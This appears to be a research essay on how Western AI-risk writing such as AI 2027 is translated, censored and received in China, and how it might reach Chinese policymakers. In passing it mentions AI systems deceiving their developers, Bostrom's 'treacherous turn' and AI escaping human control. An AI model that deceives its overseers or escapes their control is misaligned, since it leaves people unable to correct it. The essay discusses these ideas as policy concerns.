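Authors seldom describe what a translator removed from their work, but Zilan Qian did so for ChinaTalk. The business outlet 36Kr had published a heavily shortened translation of Qian's comparison of American "AI girlfriends" and Chinese "AI boyfriends". 36Kr replaced the opening, which compared American and Chinese regulation, with its own introduction. It cut the section that traced Beijing's interest in AI boyfriends to low birth rates and to the government's use of the label "leftover women" for unmarried women, so the translation mentioned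 the stigma but not the government's part in creating it. 36Kr also dropped a discussion of whether the Chinese app Talkie could become a security threat to the United States, condensed the details about sexual content, and changed the "Great Firewall" to the "Great Wall".

Qian guessed that the cuts were made partly for political reasons and partly for length, and was not entirely sorry, because relatives in China could finally read the article without worrying that it would get its author into trouble.

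### Why China goes missing

Length explains some of the cuts. A short article has to leave out most of a 71-page scenario, and 36Kr's translator may simply have found Qian's piece too long. But length can't explain the changes of wording, since "large state entities" is longer than "CCP" and the Chinese for "Great Wall" (长城) is only one character shorter than the word for "firewall" (防火墙). It also doesn't explain why a site that published almost all of a 19,000-word essay removed the passages about the Party.

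Both studies identify self-censorship as the most likely explanation, and the rules for public accounts give writers ample reason to censor themselves. There is little sign of a state order, which would probably have produced more uniform cuts. Liu Pangpang kept the material on China's awakening, and Wallstreetcn kept the material on Taiwan. An instruction from an editor is much harder to rule out, because the published text looks the same whoever made the cut. AI Era's article appeared on WeChat before The Paper ran it, which suggests that the omissions began with AI Era rather than with the state outlet's editors.

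Duff adds that readers may care more about new technology than about geopolitics, which would also help explain why "Superintelligence Strategy" had only six articles. The Zhihu thread is evidence against this, since US-China competition and chip controls came up repeatedly. It seems more plausible that outlets drop material to avoid annoying the audience they depend on, as many users in the thread hated how *AI 2027* portrays China. This commercial motive would lead to much the same omissions as fear of the regulator.

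Some writers kept the US-China rivalry. The post on Juejin called *AI 2027* "a science fiction article" and covered the race, the theft and Taiwan. A blogger named Liu Wei described Chinese spies stealing the model and a Chinese AI betraying its makers, but referred to China by a nickname, 东大 (literally "East Big"). Liu left out the more hopeful of the two endings, in which people keep some control, and so made the scenario look more fatalistic than it is. Liu's blog runs on WordPress, which is awkward to use from the mainland, so the author may live elsewhere.

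jeanne_ and eeeee hoped that omissions might show how seriously Beijing takes AGI. If it became a national-security priority, they expected more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, tighter limits on domestic discussion, and an official message about China's own ambitions. The *AI 2027* website opened in the mainland without a VPN in April 2025, and a year later Duff found all four essays apparently still accessible. This says little about official thinking. As one commenter pointed out, the firewall works from a blacklist, and a site as obscure as this one may never get onto it.

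### What the omission rates can show

Of the sources, 57% did not mention US-China competition. This figure doesn't show how much was censored, because neither study checked how often Western coverage omits the topic. An American article about Amodei's forecast for office jobs, for example, might not mention China either. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked for a comparison with Western coverage.

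Another commenter supplied a small part of the missing baseline, a column about *AI 2027* from Business Weekly Taiwan. Mainland rules did not apply to the columnist, but the column, read in English translation, does not mention Chinese theft, DeepCent or an awakening in Beijing. The columnist warns only of governments and companies that race "solely to outpace competitors", and mentions China once, as the target of American chip controls that Kokotajlo had predicted. One column proves little, but it shows that a writer can leave out the rivalry even when not subject to mainland censorship.

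The rate also depends heavily on the essay. Duff's percentages imply that about half of the sources on "Situational Awareness" and "Superintelligence Strategy" mentioned the competition. Without the sources on Amodei, the overall share would rise from 43% to roughly 56%. *AI 2027* is a story about two countries, which makes China hard to avoid. Amodei also writes at length about bioweapons, jobs and AI systems with goals of their own, and a summary can cover all of these without mentioning China. The 18% for his essay may reflect its range as well as its summarisers' caution.

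Deleted posts could also have inflated the omission rates. Both studies covered only articles that were still online, so if platforms had removed some of the franker ones, Chinese writers would look more cautious than they were.

The percentages are more useful as a guide to what readers learned than as evidence of deliberate cutting. Fewer than one in five of these articles on Amodei mentioned US-China competition at all. The near-complete translation is much stronger evidence of deliberate cutting than any of the rates, because it keeps the paragraphs on either side of each gap.

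## Whether the writing reaches researchers and officials

View counts show that people opened the translated essays, but not whether those people included a laboratory director or an official of the CAC, the internet regulator, or whether anyone acted differently after reading. Readership is now fairly well documented, but the readers' identities are mostly guesswork, and influence is visible only in a few cases that researchers have traced in detail.

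Chinese AI researchers very probably know the essays' arguments, but many don't need a translation. Logogram points out that these researchers, especially the younger ones, follow the debate on X and other foreign platforms. A Chinese engineer who mentions *AI 2027* may have learned of it from AI Era, the English original or a colleague. It is even harder to tell whether the writing reaches officials, because nobody seems to have surveyed what they read on WeChat. The practical alternative is to start with a text that officials or their advisers wrote and trace its ideas back to their sources.

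### From foreign debates to Chinese rules

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) examines the origins of the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media. Its author, Matt Sheehan, studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In Sheehan's account, top leaders set a direction but don't write the rules. Proposals come from academics, journalists, think tanks and company researchers, many of whom follow foreign debates closely. The Cyberspace Administration of China has limited AI expertise of its own, so its officials may consult more than a hundred specialists on one regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it.

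Journalists introduced the discussion of deepfakes. The first state media article on the subject, in August 2018, reported on an American defence project to detect fake videos, and almost every early article after it cited American research. Company researchers then changed the term. In May 2020 Tencent's think tank argued that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis", which had never appeared in state media. Less than two years later, the CAC used the new term in the title of a draft regulation.

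The clearest case of writing reaching officials is a long article that the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020 about food-delivery riders who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. It used years of research by Chinese sociologists, who had drawn on American work about algorithms and culture. The article went viral, and within about a year the CAC had written protections for such workers into its rules on recommendation algorithms.

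Sheehan's evidence varies in strength. It is most direct for the *Renwu* article, which advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan was the spark. The foreign origin of the algorithm registry, where companies must file details of their systems, is much less certain. One expert mentioned New York City's directory of algorithms during the consultations, but a Chinese law scholar had called for a registry in 2016, and the Chinese state has long kept registers of many things, from building projects to websites. Sheehan could not establish how Tencent's term got into the draft, because most drafting happens in private.

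So a long article that spreads online can change a Chinese regulation. But *Renwu* described harm to delivery drivers, whom its readers met at their own front doors, and the CAC is unusually sensitive to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion. No essay on superintelligence is known to have caused a comparable outcry in China. The part of this account that applies best to catastrophic risks is the influence of experts. Sheehan (2024) observes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that academics tend to fill government advisory bodies in China, whereas company executives often dominate the American debate.

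### What the experts had read

Gao Wen directs a major AI laboratory, sits on several government advisory bodies and, as of 2024, was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. In 2021 Gao, Huang Tiejun and five colleagues published *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"). A Chinese Academy of Engineering advisory project funded the work, so its intended audience probably included policymakers.

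It borrows several ideas from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One is the "treacherous turn", in which a system obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Another is Bostrom's list of four ways to give an AI safe motives: specify its rules or goals directly, limit its ambitions, enhance a system that already has good motives, or have it work out the right standards for itself. It also uses his example of an AI that must keep people smiling and could do so by stimulating their facial muscles. It ends by warning that an intelligence explosion leads to catastrophe by default.

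The reference list includes the English editions of *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, the English paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", several Chinese journals, a newspaper and a science news site, but nothing from WeChat, Zhihu or Bilibili. Scholars seldom cite social media even when they read it, so this alone is weak evidence that the platforms had no influence. But according to Logogram, Huang was writing about recursively self-improving machines as early as 2015, long before anyone wrote the essays that AI Era and its competitors now summarise. WeChat writers of the period also liked *Superintelligence*, and the simplest explanation is that researchers and WeChat writers both got their ideas from the book.

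The journal's website has recorded about 23,800 visits to the article, far fewer than a popular Zhihu thread gets, but Gao's standing made it important.

Such reading may not change what experts do. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but Logogram finds that BAAI, the Beijing lab Huang now chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou Bowen started speaking publicly about safety later than Huang, but Zhou's Shanghai AI Lab does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Logogram also finds it plausible that some experts comment on AI risk largely to be seen as among the world's farsighted scientists.

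### How China got a safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) started in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and BAAI, and presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

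In their account, the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute spread through people who met or signed statements together. Leading Chinese academics signed an international statement on extinction risk in May 2023 and an open letter with Western scientists that October. China then attended the summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded to remarks by Tegmark with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai bid for the role over the following months.

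Online essays and videos don't figure in this history. That may partly reflect the method, since interviewees who attend summits will tend to remember summits. But the main figures didn't need a WeChat public account to learn what Western scientists thought. They included the policy scholar Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. All three had long-standing contacts abroad.

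CnAISDA's effect inside China is less clear. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to secure a place in international discussions. Its name puts safety before development in English but reverses the order in Chinese.

### Loss of control in the 2026 safety framework

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, came out on 14 September. The framework, drafted under the CAC's guidance, says in its preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, although it also calls innovation the first priority. The framework is guidance,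 not law. In a television interview on News 1+1, reposted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng described it as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies.

The preface discusses loss of control alongside more immediate dangers, such as automated cyberattacks and risks that spread from computer networks to the physical world. Wen thought the main change from the earlier versions was the attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions.

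Translated essays can't have introduced officials to the idea of losing control of AI. TC260's first framework covered it in 2024, before *AI 2027* or Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" were published. Advisers to the science ministry had written in 2021 that AI must always remain under human control, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the principle in October 2023.

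The concern about recursive self-improvement is more likely to reflect their influence, because *AI 2027* is largely about AI that speeds up AI research. But Huang, Gao and colleagues had described the same process in 2021. Officials could also have learned of it from news reports. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published on the day of the framework's release, reported that warnings from Anthropic researchers had drawn attention in China. Popular coverage could still plausibly have made the subject familiar to the many officials outside the drafting group who comment on such texts before publication, but nobody has shown that it did.

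Officials use WeChat to tell the public what they think about AI safety. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) credits its announcement of the framework to the CAC's WeChat account, 网信中国. This doesn't show whether officials also read AI safety writing there.

### What a sceptic saw in 2023

In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), Lao Mein, a Chinese user of the forum LessWrong, argued that Western readers were mistaking a routine Chinese guideline on AI for a sign that Beijing might accept a treaty. Lao Mein wrote that the Chinese forums on AI safety consisted mostly of expatriates and people living abroad, who posted in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. Lao Mein considered Concordia AI the only significant organisation and wrote that just one group did technical alignment work, which its founder funded personally. In a follow-up that May, Lao Mein guessed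 that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety.

One commenter objected that the first post contained almost no evidence. Another had given an interview about AI safety to the magazine *Sanlian Life Week* (三联生活周刊), which got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. A few readers interested in AI safety or effective altruism then contacted the commenter. This is one person's report, but it is a rare case of a WeChat article leading identifiable readers to act. Lao Mein didn't think the Chinese public was hostile, and said people found the subject interesting, thought about it briefly and forgot it. Colleagues said they would consider working on it if a company paid well.

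The description of the field soon became outdated. By the end of May, prominent Chinese scientists had signed the statement on extinction risk, and BAAI held its full-day safety forum in June. Concordia's counts show that research groups on frontier safety multiplied. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed a domestic set of safety commitments. Expatriate forums are now a small part of the field.

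Lao Mein's view of how Beijing makes decisions has held up better. Lao Mein wrote that rational arguments can influence the government, but mostly when Chinese experts make them, and that no sensible politician would overrule those experts because of alarm online. Sheehan's research and the history of CnAISDA support this view.

### What follows for dialogues and authors

Track 2 dialogues are policy meetings between non-officials from two countries; in Track 1.5, officials also attend. Western participants can assume that senior Chinese scientists know the case for catastrophic risk and don't need an introductory talk. Yao and Xue co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in 2023, and in March 2024 Yao signed a joint statement in Beijing on red lines for AI development.

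This assumption is less safe for officials. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a meeting where CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that staff of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, resorted to metaphors. That was some years ago, and the regulators have learned a good deal since. But one member of CnAISDA, an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, has little connection to AI, so even a delegation on AI safety may include people who are new to the subject.

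Chinese participants may know a particular essay only from an incomplete version. Wallstreetcn's translation of Amodei's essay leaves out most of its accusations against the Party, and someone who relied on AI Era's timeline may not know that *AI 2027* describes a race with China. Organisers could circulate the passages under discussion in both languages beforehand. Western participants also have reading to do, and Framework 3.0 is available in full in English.

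Writing that casts China as the enemy can still find Chinese readers, as the million or so views for *AI 2027* suggest. But editors cut the offending passages, and sometimes part of the safety argument with them. Such passages also make an essay harder for a Chinese expert to use. Lao Mein imagined a scientist telling a friend in the Politburo about Americans who wanted treaties to limit AI while their country was trying to cripple China's AI. A real example came in September 2026, when the interviewer on News 1+1 raised an American technology executive's call to slow down AI development and, in the same question, mentioned the claim that Chinese leadership in AI would endanger American national security.

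A neutral tone won't remove all suspicion. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), Chinese authorities regard closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a possible threat to national security, so an essay about the dangers of these models may strengthen the case for China to catch up. Authors who believe the Chinese government is one of the dangers have good reason to say so, since American policymakers also read their work. They could publish the technical argument as a separate text, which an editor can translate without cutting anything. That wouldn't work for *AI 2027*, whose safety argument depends on the race between the US and China.

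Some advocates think that demonstrations would persuade Chinese labs and leaders better than translated essays. An engineer can check an experiment in which a model deceives its developers without having to trust the American who wrote about it. Sheehan's history offers some support for this view. In February 2019 an internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a television clip, and two months later legislators announced amendments to the civil code to deal with such fakes. A face-swapping app topped the download charts that August, and new CAC rules followed in November. But the *Renwu* article also had an effect, and it was a piece of writing. Deepfakes and the exhaustion of delivery riders were both harms that people could see around them, and this seems to have mattered more than whether the harms were demonstrated or written about.

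An experiment on a Chinese model by a Chinese lab would come closest to that. Singer and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders may worry more about dangers from Chinese systems than from foreign ones that most citizens can't use. They advise foreigners to spend less effort on formal agreements and more on helping shared technical concerns enter Chinese governance independently. For a Western researcher, helping a Chinese group repeat an experiment is therefore probably more useful than commissioning another translation, because the group's members can take the result to officials themselves. American law may limit such help. BAAI, for example, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names.
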